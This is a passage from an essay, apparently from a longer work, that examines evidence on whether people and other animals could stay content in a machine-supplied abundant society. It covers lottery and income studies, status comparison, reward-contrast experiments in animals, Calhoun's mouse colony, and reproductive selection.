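| Mental health (recent good and bad feelings) | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

On the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 10, the effect on life satisfaction is about 0.07 of a point and the effect on happiness about 0.03. Both effects are small, but Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that $100,000 would pay out only about $6,000 a year for twenty years. On that basis, the effect on life satisfaction is about as large as the ordinary difference between richer and poorer Swedes, and the effect on happiness is about a third as large.

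The effect on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect was 0.058 for life satisfaction and 0.038 for happiness, the latter just short of statistical significance. Only satisfaction with finances declined with time. Early and late winners may have differed in other ways, but Lindqvist and colleagues have little doubt that winners have still not fully adapted after more than a decade.

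That conclusion is secure for life satisfaction, but the evidence about feelings is weaker. The estimated effects on the two measures closest to feeling were so near zero that the winnings may not have changed them at all. The survey also cannot show whether the winners were much happier in the first year or two, because nobody questioned them before the fifth year.

Lindqvist and colleagues put the Illinois result on the same scale as their own. The American winners were 0.014 of a standard deviation happier than the controls for every $100,000 they won, almost the same as the Swedish figure of 0.016. The average Illinois prize was worth nearly $1.2 million in 2011 money, so the typical winner was about 0.17 of a standard deviation happier than the controls, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.4 below them to 0.7 above. The Illinois study got its reputation because readers took "no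 significant difference" to mean "no difference".

### Money that keeps coming

To see feelings rise and then fall, researchers have to ask the same people several times, as some experiments with cash grants have done. Most of these took place in poor countries. Lindqvist and colleagues note that unconditional grants improved well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, though not in Ecuador. Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, covering about 117,000 people. After two years on average, recipients were about 0.1 of a standard deviation better off in well-being and mental health. Poor people escaping hardship can therefore feel better for some time, but the result is weak evidence about people who already have enough.

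In *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (2022), Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn tested a wider range of incomes. Two anonymous donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, with another 100 people as controls. The recipients had to spend the money within three months, and they were still happier than the controls three months after that. Happiness rose about three times as much among recipients in the poorer countries as among those in the richer ones, and people with household incomes above about $123,000 showed no detectable gain.

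The clearest sign that the benefits of extra money fade comes from a US experiment, which Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024). For three years, 1,000 adults with low incomes received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 controls received $50 a month. The larger payments raised household income by about 40 per cent. In the first year, the people who received them were less stressed than the controls and had better mental health. By the second year the improvement in mental health had gone, although the payments continued, and the researchers could rule out even very small effects.

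In a German experiment, by contrast, about 120 single adults who received €1,200 a month for three years remained more satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported better mental health and worked about as many hours as the control group, according to a 2025 report by the German Institute for Economic Research.

The second premise, that evolved incentives keep adjusting, predicts the American result, but the German result counts against full adjustment. The samples, benefits systems and questions all differed, so it is hard to say why the results diverge. Recipients in both countries also knew the payments would stop after three years. Machines that provided for people's whole lives would remove the worry about support ending, but no experiment has come close to testing the effect of such a guarantee.

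### Income and daily feeling

Surveys of income cover many more people, most of whom have had years to get used to what they earn. If feelings adapted completely and income had no other link with happiness, rich and poor would feel much the same from day to day. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily feelings improved with income only up to a point between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, so feelings varied little with income in the upper half of the scale. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit, and the two sides reanalysed his data together.

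Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, used more than 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who answered phone prompts at various times about how they felt right then. Each doubling of income went with about the same increase in average happiness, and the rise continued well past $200,000. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this continued rise because they had asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had smiled a lot the day before. Nearly all well-off people answered yes, so the questions could identify the miserable but not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

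The increase is small. On a scale of 100, median happiness was about five points higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That is about four doublings of income, so each doubling went with a rise of little more than one point. Killingsworth and colleagues note that in the older survey, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much to mood as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache.

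Killingsworth and colleagues also found that for the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, the benefit of higher income seemed to stop at about $100,000. They suggest that the miseries that remain above that income, such as bereavement and depression, may be ones that money does not relieve. If so, the same miseries would presumably persist in an abundant society. But Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, shows that the evidence for a threshold is weak. Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 figure from the earlier study and fitted separate lines on either side of it, which allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line fitted about as well, and any flattening began only above $200,000, where the data included few people.

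None of this shows that income causes the difference. Cheerful people may find it easier to get and keep well-paid jobs. Rohrer and Wenz (2024) add, in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, that a claim about what money does for "the unhappy group" holds only if people keep roughly the same rank in happiness as their incomes change. The least happy people on $200,000 may be different people from those who would be least happy on $50,000.

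The link between income and daily feeling also depends on how researchers measure feeling. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American time-use diaries and of a German panel survey that found no relation between income and daily happiness. *The increasing cost of happiness* (Morris, Kettlewell and Glozier, 2021) reports that in Australia, the income at which extra money starts to matter less for happiness rose faster than prices between 2001 and 2019. This would happen if people's standards rose with general prosperity, but also if people compared themselves with their neighbours.

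### The very rich

Ordinary surveys provide little evidence about great wealth, because they include few rich people and usually put them all in one top bracket. In the self-published *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared his general American sample with two groups of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, surveyed by other researchers. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), the wealthy groups averaged between 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, against about 4.6 for people earning $100,000 a year. The gap is large, but the comparison combines separate surveys, and people who get rich and agree to be surveyed may have been unusually cheerful before they became wealthy.

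In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, Killingsworth said that the continued rise in happiness with wealth counts against the worry that people chase things that don't make them happy. It also counts against Robson and Samuelson's idea that people mistakenly expect lasting gains, but only if the wealth came before the happiness.

Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues studied the larger of the two wealthy samples and found that millionaires who had earned their wealth were moderately happier than those who had inherited it. Someone born into an abundant society is more like an heir than an entrepreneur, so their gain in happiness might be smaller than Killingsworth's figures suggest. But the results for heirs don't support the idea that wealth without effort makes people miserable.

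### News and mood

The findings so far look inconsistent, with joy fading in some studies and gains lasting in others. Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, offer a way to reconcile them. These two economists treat happiness as the sum of two components. Elation is the reaction to recent news about how well one's life will go, taken as a whole. Baseline mood is a lasting response to circumstances, even when those circumstances are unchanging and entirely predictable. In symbols close to those used earlier,

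*F* = *e* + *b*(*c*),

where *e* is elation and *c* stands for a person's lasting circumstances. Elation fades because news gets old. Baseline mood does not have to fade, and Kimball and Willis compare it to health. Nobody can buy it directly, but people can buy or arrange things that contribute to it, such as better sleep or more time with friends, and many are mistaken about which things those are.

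A person can lose most of an initial rise in mood and still keep a lasting gain. Suppose a man learns that machines will supply everything he needs for life. His baseline mood rises from 1 to 1.5 because he no longer works nights, and the news adds elation that starts at 6 and halves every month. His mood is 7.5 at first and about 1.5 a year later. More than nine tenths of the initial rise has gone, but he still feels better than he did before the news and will continue to. A researcher could report either strong adaptation or a lasting benefit, depending on whether they compared the thirteenth month with the first month or with the year before the news.

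In the simple rule given earlier, *b* was fixed, but here some of the things abundance supplies can change it. If Kimball and Willis are right, the weak reading (that abundance alone never raises long-run contentment) is false for anyone whose mood suffers from overwork or money worries. The Swedish winners' slightly greater satisfaction with their spare time hints at such an effect.

The theory also implies that the woman born into abundance gets no elation from it. Abundance is never news to her, because she has always known that the machines will provide, so how she feels depends entirely on her baseline mood. Kimball and Willis quote the zoologist Desmond Morris, who describes contentment as "the mood when life is good" and happiness as the sensation when life suddenly improves. By his definitions, she misses the happiness of gaining abundance but can still be content.

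### How much people want

Contentment also requires having no strong urge for more, and economists often assume that human wants are unlimited. Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno tested that assumption in *Evidence from 33 Countries Challenges the Assumption of Unlimited Wants* (2022). They asked nearly 8,000 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose the lottery prize that would let them live it. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, all with the same chance of winning, so a person with unlimited wants should choose $100 billion.

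In every country, only a minority chose the top prize. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people said that $10 million or less would be enough, and in some, most chose $1 million or less. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they placed more value on success and power.

This moderately weakens the idea that desire always exceeds supply, which the argument needs. The evidence is limited because the question was hypothetical. People named a sum that seemed enough in their current circumstances, but their standards might rise once they had it, leading them to name a larger one. Asking them again after they had lived on the money for ten years would test this. Ten million dollars is also far more than most of them will ever have, so the answers show that their wants were finite but not that they would be cheap to satisfy.

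*High Life Satisfaction Reported among Small-Scale Societies with Limited Incomes* (2024), by Eric Galbraith and colleagues, offers evidence that people can be satisfied with their lives on little money. They surveyed 2,966 people from Indigenous and other local communities at 19 sites around the world. Most of the sites had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year, and about a third of the households had no cash income. Average life satisfaction was still 6.8 out of 10. The lowest site average was 5.1, and four sites averaged above 8, as high as in the happiest rich countries.

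These communities were not living in abundance, and many had a history of dispossession. They also had food, shelter and company that they did not buy, so a low cash income overstates their poverty. Their ratings are still evidence about baseline happiness. The middle reading holds only if natural selection leaves every creature with an uncomfortable baseline. If thousands of people rate their lives well above the midpoint with very little money and no treatment to change their feelings, that looks doubtful for humans. The Swedish lottery players' answers also suggest this, since their happiness averaged 7.1 out of 10 and most of them had won only small sums.

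### The trouble with ratings

All these human findings rely on self-reports, and a person's rating can change when her feelings have not. Suppose a winner's mood rises permanently from what she would once have called a 6 to what she would once have called an 8. After some years among cheerful, comfortable friends, she might consider her new mood normal and call it a 6. Her ratings would then suggest complete adaptation even though her feelings had not adapted. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who knows she ought to be grateful may give a high rating out of duty.

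A scale that ends at 10 also limits how much ratings can rise. A person who already answers 8 can go up by only two points, even if their income grows a hundredfold. If wealth and ratings are only weakly related, the scale is probably part of the reason.

The steps on the scale may also be unequal. If the step from 1 to 2 covered a much greater difference in feeling than the step from 8 to 9, averages could point in the wrong direction. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated how unequal the scale would have to be to remove the effect on life satisfaction. The difference between the 0.1th and the 1st percentile would have to be over a hundred times as large as the difference between the 10th and the 99.9th. That is very unlikely, so their result on life satisfaction seems robust.

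Comparisons across cultures are less reliable. Languages divide up words such as "satisfied" differently, some cultures discourage complaint or boasting, and people who have seen little of other ways of life may imagine a more modest "best possible life" at the top of the scale. In *The influence of evolution on subjective well-being*, Dézèque (2022) rejects the classic picture of a treadmill on which riches bring no lasting gain. He discusses poor Bangladeshi fishermen who report well-being on a par with that of wealthy Westerners, and argues that if evolution biases people towards rating their own lives highly, it would be rash to conclude from such scores that wealth is not worth seeking. The same caution applies to the 19 communities. Their scores make it unlikely that their members are generally miserable, but a half-point difference between a village and a rich country may mean nothing.

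### Reward shifts in other animals

A claim about every evolved creature needs evidence from other animals as well as humans. Animals can't report how satisfied they are, so experimenters have looked for shifts in their standards by measuring how hard they work and how eagerly they eat.

Leo Crespi reported the classic experiment in *Quantitative Variation of Incentive and Performance in the White Rat* (1942). He trained hungry rats to run along an alley to food, which varied in amount from one small unit to 256. When he switched rats from 256 units to 16, they soon ran more slowly than rats that had received 16 all along. Psychologists now call this successive negative contrast. Both groups were now getting the same amount of food, so the difference suggests that the switched rats were comparing 16 units with what they remembered.

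Crespi also found the reverse. Rats that moved up from a tiny reward to the middling one ran faster than rats that had always had the middling one. Later experimenters have had much more trouble reproducing this. Charles Flaherty's *Incentive Relativity* (1996) reviews the many studies that followed, which often used sugar water. A rat that drinks a 32 per cent sugar solution for ten days and then gets a 4 per cent solution drinks less of it than a rat that has only ever had the 4 per cent solution. After a few days it drinks normally again.

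Not every species shows this effect. In 1967 Martha Lowes and Jeff Bitterman shifted goldfish from forty worms to four, and the fish responded no more slowly than fish that had always had four. Mauricio Papini's review, *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* (2014), reports that experimenters have also looked for the effect in toads and turtles without finding it, while several mammals show it clearly. Papini concludes that it probably evolved in the ancestors of mammals. Some findings don't fit this pattern, however. Esteban Freidin and colleagues (2009) found the effect in starlings, and Stephanie Wendt and colleagues (2019) found it in garden ants, but Stefanie Riemer and colleagues (2018) did not find it in two groups of pet and kennelled dogs.

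The goldfish are the most direct evidence against the universal form of the second premise. They evolved by natural selection and learn from reward, but under these conditions they seem not to compare that reward with a remembered standard. A defender of the premise can reply that the fish may lack feelings, in which case they could not be content anyway, or that a different test would reveal a comparison this one missed. Both replies are reasonable, but the first would exclude much of the animal kingdom from the premise, and the second would need an experiment to support it.

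Even in rats, contrast supports less of the argument than it appears to, because it shows what happens when a reward gets worse, and in the abundant society the supply never gets worse. An animal could have a standard that troubles it only when rewards shrink, and live untroubled on a steady supply for years. Crespi's rats suggest this, because before the switch, those on large rewards kept running faster than those on small ones. If the standard had caught up completely and governed their running, both groups would have ended up running at the same speed. However, running speed shows how strongly an animal wants the food, and may be a poor measure of how much the animal enjoys it.

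In *Sensitivity to Reward Loss as an Indicator of Animal Emotion and Welfare*, Oliver Burman and colleagues (2008) cut the food reward of two groups of rats, one living in bare cages and the other in cages with shelter and objects to explore. The rats in bare cages took longer to get over the loss. Depressed people also react strongly to losses, so Burman and colleagues took this as a sign that the rats in bare cages were in a worse mood. If they are right, the better cages still benefited the other rats after those rats had got used to them.

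### Hunger and sleep

Hunger resists adaptation however plentiful food is, because feelings adapt to lasting changes and the effects of a meal are temporary. The body uses up the food and needs more.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward is the reduction of a drive, so a meal that removes the same amount of hunger gives the same reward each time. Suppose a woman's hunger rises by 20 units between breakfast and dinner, and dinner removes all 20, giving a reward of 20. If her hunger rises by 20 again the next day, dinner gives the same reward. It will still do so in thirty years if her body keeps using energy at the same rate.

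In *Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971), the physiologist Michel Cabanac showed that pleasure closely follows bodily need. People who had fasted found sweet water pleasant, but they found the same drink unpleasant after swallowing a lot of sugar. Cool water on the hand felt pleasant to overheated people and unpleasant to chilled ones. The pleasure fades within a meal or a bath and returns when the body needs food, warmth or cooling again.

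Other enjoyments wear out faster, and no bodily need restores them. Curmei and colleagues collect several examples, all measured on 100-point scales. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. Liking for a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute, and liking for paintings fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. Another song can replace the first, and an abundant society would have plenty of songs. Similarly, people who have had enough of one dish often still want another.

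Appetites also persist when supplies are short. In the 1940s the physiologist Ancel Keys and colleagues kept 36 healthy volunteers on about half their usual food for 24 weeks. *The Biology of Human Starvation* (1950) records that the men did not get used to it and food came to dominate their thoughts and conversation. An animal that stopped minding hunger would starve, so natural selection should favor animals whose hunger stays at full strength.

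Sleep is a partial exception, because someone who stays awake for sixteen hours is tired again every night, however comfortable the bed. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, restricted volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The volunteers' attention got steadily worse, but after the first few days they felt only slightly sleepier. This is adaptation to a shortage, though, and it does not suggest that a rested person would stop enjoying sleep.

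Appetites that return, such as hunger, weaken the premise that incentives must adjust to what a creature can still gain. A fixed standard can keep motivating the creature indefinitely, because its condition keeps falling below that standard. These appetites also suggest that a contented animal would be better served by letting some needs build up than by the perfect service described earlier, which holds every need at its set point. If machines let the woman get moderately hungry before dinner, she would enjoy dinner every evening and never get used to the pleasure.

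A creature that ate and slept well would still have many hours to fill, and supplies alone can't satisfy some recurring appetites. Sexual desire returns as reliably as hunger, but satisfying it usually depends on another creature being willing, and that creature may prefer a different partner.

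## Status, rivalry and reproduction when goods are plentiful

A willing partner is one of several things that machines can't produce on request. They can build the woman any house she describes, but they can't give her the one on the headland if her neighbour already lives there. They can't give her a friend's undivided attention while the friend is giving it to someone else, or make her the best singer in town if another woman sings better. If she and her brother each want to decide how the town is run, at least one of them will be disappointed.

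The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the strict sense, a positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than others, and rank is the clearest case. Whether the house on the headland is one depends on why the woman wants it. If she wants the view, machines could build her another headland or a convincing simulation, but a copy is useless if she wants the address that everyone in town envies.

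People care about position for practical reasons as well as out of envy. Legal Planet's *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good* (2010) cites research in which people preferred a $300,000 house in a city where the median was $200,000 to a $400,000 house where the median was $600,000. One explanation is that parents want the better schools, which tend to be in the more expensive parts of a city. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that other people's spending often does this kind of tangible harm, which people cannot escape by deciding not to be envious. Machines that taught every child well would remove much of this harm, but parents who wanted their child to be the best in the class would still be competing, since not every child can be.

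### When everyone has more

A simple formula shows how comparison could cancel the benefit of plenty:

*u* = own consumption − θ × average consumption.

Here *u* is a person's satisfaction, and θ sets how much other people's consumption reduces it. If three people consume 10, 20 and 30 units, an average of 20, and θ is 1, their satisfactions are −10, 0 and 10, which average zero. If machines then give everyone ten times as much, consumption rises to 100, 200 and 300. Satisfaction becomes −100, 0 and 100, which still averages zero.

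If θ is below 1, average satisfaction is (1 − θ) times average consumption, so it rises when everyone has more, though the poorest person's satisfaction does not always rise with it.

| θ | Average satisfaction, before | Average, after | Poorest person, before | Poorest person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 40 | −6 | −60 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 160 | 6 | 60 |

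The poorest person loses because consumption is measured in absolute units, so a tenfold increase for everyone also makes the gaps ten times as wide. If people respond to proportions instead, as income surveys suggest, the same increase leaves everyone as well off as before when θ is 1, and better off when θ is lower.

The formula resembles the earlier rule for feelings, with other people's consumption as the reference point. If machines gave all three people equal shares and θ were 1, nobody would be ahead or behind, so each would be at their baseline mood, which may be comfortable. Comparison threatens contentment mainly where people have unequal amounts of something they care about.

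### How much people mind being behind

For *Is more always better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

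We can use the formula to get a rough estimate of θ from this choice. In thousands of dollars, the first world is worth 50 − 25θ and the second 100 − 200θ, so the first is better if θ is more than about 0.29. About half the respondents therefore answered as if their θ were above that figure.

Respondents were much less competitive about holidays. Most preferred having four weeks off while others had eight to having two weeks off while others had one, although the options had the same proportions as in the question about income. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, economist Robin Hanson's digest of such surveys, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the things for which position mattered most. In a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, position mattered least for health and safety, among other things. This is fairly good news for the abundant society, which would supply leisure and medicine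 generously. Good looks are a harder case. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that if cosmetic surgery made everyone better-looking, it is not clear that people would be happier.

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2005) used reports of how people feel, which choices between imaginary worlds do not show. It matched the happiness that thousands of Americans reported, in the late 1980s and again about five years later, to average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equally large fall in a person's own income, which would put θ close to 1. Because the same people answered twice, Luttmer could check whether unhappy people had simply moved to rich areas, and he concluded that they had not.

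Other studies suggest a smaller effect. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that Dutch people whose neighbours won a lottery were no less happy. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) compared countries and found that absolute income seemed to matter more than relative income. The estimates vary too much to settle on a value for θ, though it is probably above zero for most people.

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment on pay at the University of California. In 2008 a newspaper put the salaries of all the state's employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of staff and academics at three campuses about the site. A few days later they surveyed all staff and academics there, including those they hadn't emailed, about their jobs. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19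 per cent to almost half. Most of the new users had looked up colleagues in their own department.

Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, those who received the email were about a tenth of a standard deviation less satisfied with their work. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The email did not make people paid above the median more satisfied. These figures average over everyone who received the email, and many of them never visited the site, so the effect on those who did could be up to 3.6 times as large. Rank within the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

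Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who had received the email were a little less likely to answer. Card and colleagues also sent some people a dummy email about the pay of top administrators. That email lowered the response rate by about as much, so the content of the real email probably did not discourage particular people from answering.

The lopsided result is bad news for any society in which people can see their rank. In the formula, one person's loss from comparison is another's gain, but at these campuses the people at the bottom lost and nobody detectably gained. But the people at the bottom had been more satisfied with the same low salaries before they saw the website. Not knowing their rank seems to have protected them, and an abundant society could choose not to publish rankings.

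### More ladders, or less interest in them

High rank is scarce within any one pursuit, but people can create new pursuits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that a society avoids great differences in self-esteem when its members value many different things. One woman might sing, another might breed roses, and a third might win at one of the many games that people with free time can invent. If success in each pursuit were independent of success in the others, someone who tried twenty would have an 88 per cent chance of reaching the top tenth in at least one.

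This works only if people care most about the ladders on which they do well, and if the town doesn't rank the ladders. The California experiment offers some evidence that people compare themselves locally. When Card and colleagues measured the rank of non-academic staff across the whole campus instead of within a department, the damage to satisfaction looked noticeably smaller, though academics seemed to compare themselves with a wider group.

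People can also care less about rank without any brain stimulation. Hanson's digest shows that concern for position differs with sex and field of study, and about half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents would accept being the lowest-paid people around if it doubled their income. A species with no interest in rank seems biologically realistic too. Selection favours relative advantage, since what counts is having more descendants than others (Frank 2005), but an animal can achieve that without ever comparing itself with its rivals.

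Neither reply helps much when people want someone's exclusive attention. If two men love the same woman, at least one will probably be unhappy, even if the town has many choirs and chess clubs to join. Hedonic adaptation may help the rejected man, because grief over a rejection usually fades. Such disappointments make it unlikely that everybody in an abundant society would be content at every moment, but contentment can count as lasting even if it is sometimes interrupted.

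### Universe 25

An experiment on mice gives a more frightening picture of plenty. In 1968 John Calhoun, who studied animal behaviour at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into Universe 25, a pen about 2.6 metres square that they could not leave. He gave them as much food, water and nesting material as they could use, kept the pen warm and free of predators, and provided nest boxes with room for 3,840 mice.

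*Death Squared* (Calhoun, 1973) reports that the mouse population at first doubled about every 55 days, reaching 620 by day 315. Growth then slowed sharply, although most of the nest space was still empty. The population peaked at about 2,200, and the last pup to survive infancy was born around day 600. Calhoun counted 122 survivors in June 1972, and according to the magazine *Distillations*, none were left by spring 1973.

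Calhoun argued that young mice in the wild move away if they cannot find a place in the group. In the pen they stayed, and they far outnumbered the available territories and social roles. Males that failed to win a place gave up and huddled in the middle of the floor. Males with territories wore themselves out defending them, and nursing females became aggressive and attacked or abandoned their young. Pups raised this way never learned to court or to care for offspring. Some of the later males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", had glossy coats and no scars, and did nothing but eat, drink, sleep and groom.

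Calhoun thought the same could happen to people, and many of his readers panicked, according to the history podcast The Disappearing Spoon. Cabinet (2011) contrasts him with other writers on overpopulation at the time, who expected growing numbers to exhaust natural resources and cause famine, whereas his mice died out with plenty to eat.

Calhoun's mouse experiment is poor evidence about abundance. For most of the first year, the mice had unlimited food and plenty of room, and they thrived. Trouble began when the pen filled up. Calhoun had no comparison group with the same crowding and less food, or with the same food and a way out, so his results don't show that abundance caused the collapse. Even by his own account, the mice ran out of territory and social positions, which food cannot replace.

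His account may also be wrong. *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, a critical essay published online, points out that a colony bred from eight founders would have been highly inbred, that the strain was probably inbred already, and that Calhoun did not check for disease. Inbreeding or disease could cause sterility. Calhoun had also run many earlier enclosures, some of which did not go wrong, and he published few details about any of them.

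The essay describes two similar experiments, neither of which ended in collapse. In 1966 Alexander Kessler started with sixteen pairs of mice from four strains, and their numbers grew until each mouse had less than three square inches of floor. Fewer females became pregnant and many pups died, but the population levelled off and the adults were generally healthy. When he moved mice to roomier quarters, they bred normally. In 1971 Hammock found that a population of another strain stopped growing at a low density and remained stable.

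In an earlier experiment, Calhoun kept eight of the healthiest rats from a crowded enclosure and removed the rest, and none of the eight rats' offspring survived. The essay regards this as better evidence for a genetic fault than for a social one, because the crowd was gone. That conclusion seems hasty, since Calhoun believed that animals raised in a crowd never learned to be parents. He could have helped separate the two explanations by giving newborn pups from a crowded pen to normal mothers, but he did not try this.

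Nobody knows how the beautiful ones felt. They showed no urge to change their situation, which meets half of the definition of contentment, but a depressed animal might behave the same way.

### Selection after abundance

Calhoun's mice bred until their pen was crowded, and a society with far more room might eventually do the same. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) raises this possibility as an objection to Bostrom's picture of a future in which technology can provide almost anything instantly. He argues that evolution requires only that individuals reproduce at different rates and that heritable traits affect those rates. Most technological utopias would probably meet both conditions. A lineage that grows exponentially eventually reaches the limits of its resources, and everyone else has to compete with it, including those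 with no interest in reproducing.

Space travel would not prevent this. Schwitzgebel imagines descendants who spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and use almost all the energy they reach. Their territory would grow only as the cube of the time elapsed. It would be growing by about 1 per cent a year after 300 years and by about 0.1 per cent a year after 3,000, so a population that kept growing by 1 per cent a year would eventually fill it.

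A small advantage in reproduction is enough to change who lives there. Suppose that one person in a million is a striver, that strivers pass on their temperament, and that their numbers grow 1 per cent a year faster than those of contented people. The ratio of strivers to contented people after *t* years is then

0.000001 × 1.01^*t*,

which reaches 1 after about 1,390 years. About 460 years later there are a hundred strivers for every contented person. Starting from one in a billion would delay the draw by only about 700 years. A smaller advantage matters more, because at 0.1 per cent a year the strivers would need almost 14,000 years.

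Bostrom had described a bleaker version in his essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined beings that spend part of their resources on humour, love, art and play, and rivals that spend everything on work and reproduction. If such pleasures bring no competitive advantage, the rivals eventually replace those who enjoy them. Bostrom accepted that art and play can bring an advantage by advertising an individual's qualities, as a peacock's tail does, but he saw no guarantee that they always would. Schwitzgebel is more hopeful, and thinks competition could reward cooperation, loyalty and artistic taste.

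Both arguments show at most that contented creatures might not last. The claim about abundance is that such creatures cannot exist unless their feelings are altered, so a society that stayed content for a thousand years before the strivers took over would refute it. Contentment also belongs to individuals, so the woman can be content all her life whatever happens to her descendants.

Selection favours whoever leaves more descendants. The example assumed that these would be the restless, but they could be the contented. The Amish, a religious community in North America that avoids much modern technology, double their numbers about every twenty years, mainly because they have large families. Robert Biswas-Diener and colleagues (2005) interviewed Amish adults and found that most were satisfied with their lives. A contented lineage whose members wanted eight children would outgrow one whose members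 were too ambitious to have any. Its descendants would still run out of room, and those born after that would no longer live in abundance.

Turchin and Denkenberger fear that people with free time and a guaranteed income will turn to ever stronger ways of stimulating reward, stop having children and neglect their health. They think this is very unlikely to cause extinction on its own, partly because people like variety and would not all take up the same habit, but they believe it could contribute to the collapse of a civilisation. Over the long run, they expect natural selection to counter such habits by favouring minds guided more by rules than by rewards, but they doubt whether there will be enough time for this to happen.

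The doubt is reasonable. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a heritable resistance to such pleasures and keep their numbers steady, while everyone else's numbers halve each generation. Resistant people become the majority after seven generations, or roughly two centuries, but by then the population has fallen to less than 2 per cent of its original size. Today, a fall like that would probably wreck the systems that supply food and power. In a fully automated society, machines would keep those systems running, so the survivors might live as comfortably as before.

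### What it would take to limit reproduction

Schwitzgebel thinks futures without reproductive competition are unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage is enough to restart the competition. That is true only if nobody stops the lineage while it is small. If nobody could have more than a fixed number of children, strivers could not outgrow their neighbours, and his argument would fail. In the example, the strivers are still fewer than one in 900 after seven centuries, so a watchful government would have ample time to act. It would have far less time with the artificial minds that Schwitzgebel also considers, because a program that copied itself once a day could go from one in a million to half the population in twenty days.

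A limit would have to cover everyone, including people who leave for other planets, and last as long as the society wanted to stay abundant. Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could work, because any country that opted out would gain ground on the rest. Whoever enforced the policy would also have to resist exempting their own families. Imperfect enforcement could still be enough. If it cut the strivers' advantage from 1 per cent a year to 0.01 per cent, they would take about 138,000 years to draw level.

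A milder rule would give each family a fixed share of resources to divide among its descendants. Parents could have as many children as they liked, and a large family would make only its own members poorer. The rule would need strong protection against theft and political pressure, because the poor branches would soon outnumber the rich ones. It would also leave many children in poverty through no fault of their own.

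China directly limited births by restricting most urban couples to one child between about 1980 and 2015. Officials enforced the rule with fines, forced sterilisations and forced abortions, and many families hid births. Even under a humane limit, children would be among the things that an abundant society could not provide freely. A woman who longed for a fifth child and could not have one might not be content, even if machines took good care of her other four.

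Schwitzgebel sees one advantage in the competition that such limits would prevent. People struggling for room and resources would have something difficult and important to do, so they would not get bored.

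## Boredom and effort when nothing needs doing

Boredom could spoil abundance even for someone who accepts her rank. The woman's house is warm, her pantry is full, and she doesn't mind that somebody else lives on the headland. It is two in the afternoon, and she has nothing she needs to do before dinner.

*Pet Owner Perception of Ferret Boredom* (2022) uses a definition from human psychology, in which boredom is an "aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". Burn, Ng and Parker (2025) write in *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* that a bored animal tends to be restless and to seek almost any change. If it finds none, it may become drowsy and still.

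Such a feeling could have evolved because it is costly to stay with an activity that has stopped paying. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when a forager should leave a patch of food that it is using up. It does best to leave when the yield of the patch falls to the average for the whole habitat, counting travel time. If a bird can expect 8 berries a minute in its habitat, it should leave a bush whose yield has dropped from 20 a minute to 8, although plenty of berries remain. A growing discomfort that drove the bird off at about that point would serve it well. In rough terms,

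boredom = *a* − *v*, whenever *a* is greater than *v*,

where *v* is what the present activity yields and *a* is what the creature's feelings treat as available elsewhere. The yield includes practice, company and knowledge of the surroundings as well as food.

A full stomach does not reduce *a* to zero. An animal that had eaten could use its spare hours to explore or practise a skill, and animals that felt uneasy when they wasted those hours may have left more descendants. So a creature with every bodily need met can still be bored, perhaps more easily than a hungry one, which has food to find. It will escape boredom if it finds an activity that engages it, or if its ancestors gained so little from being busy that its *a* is very low.

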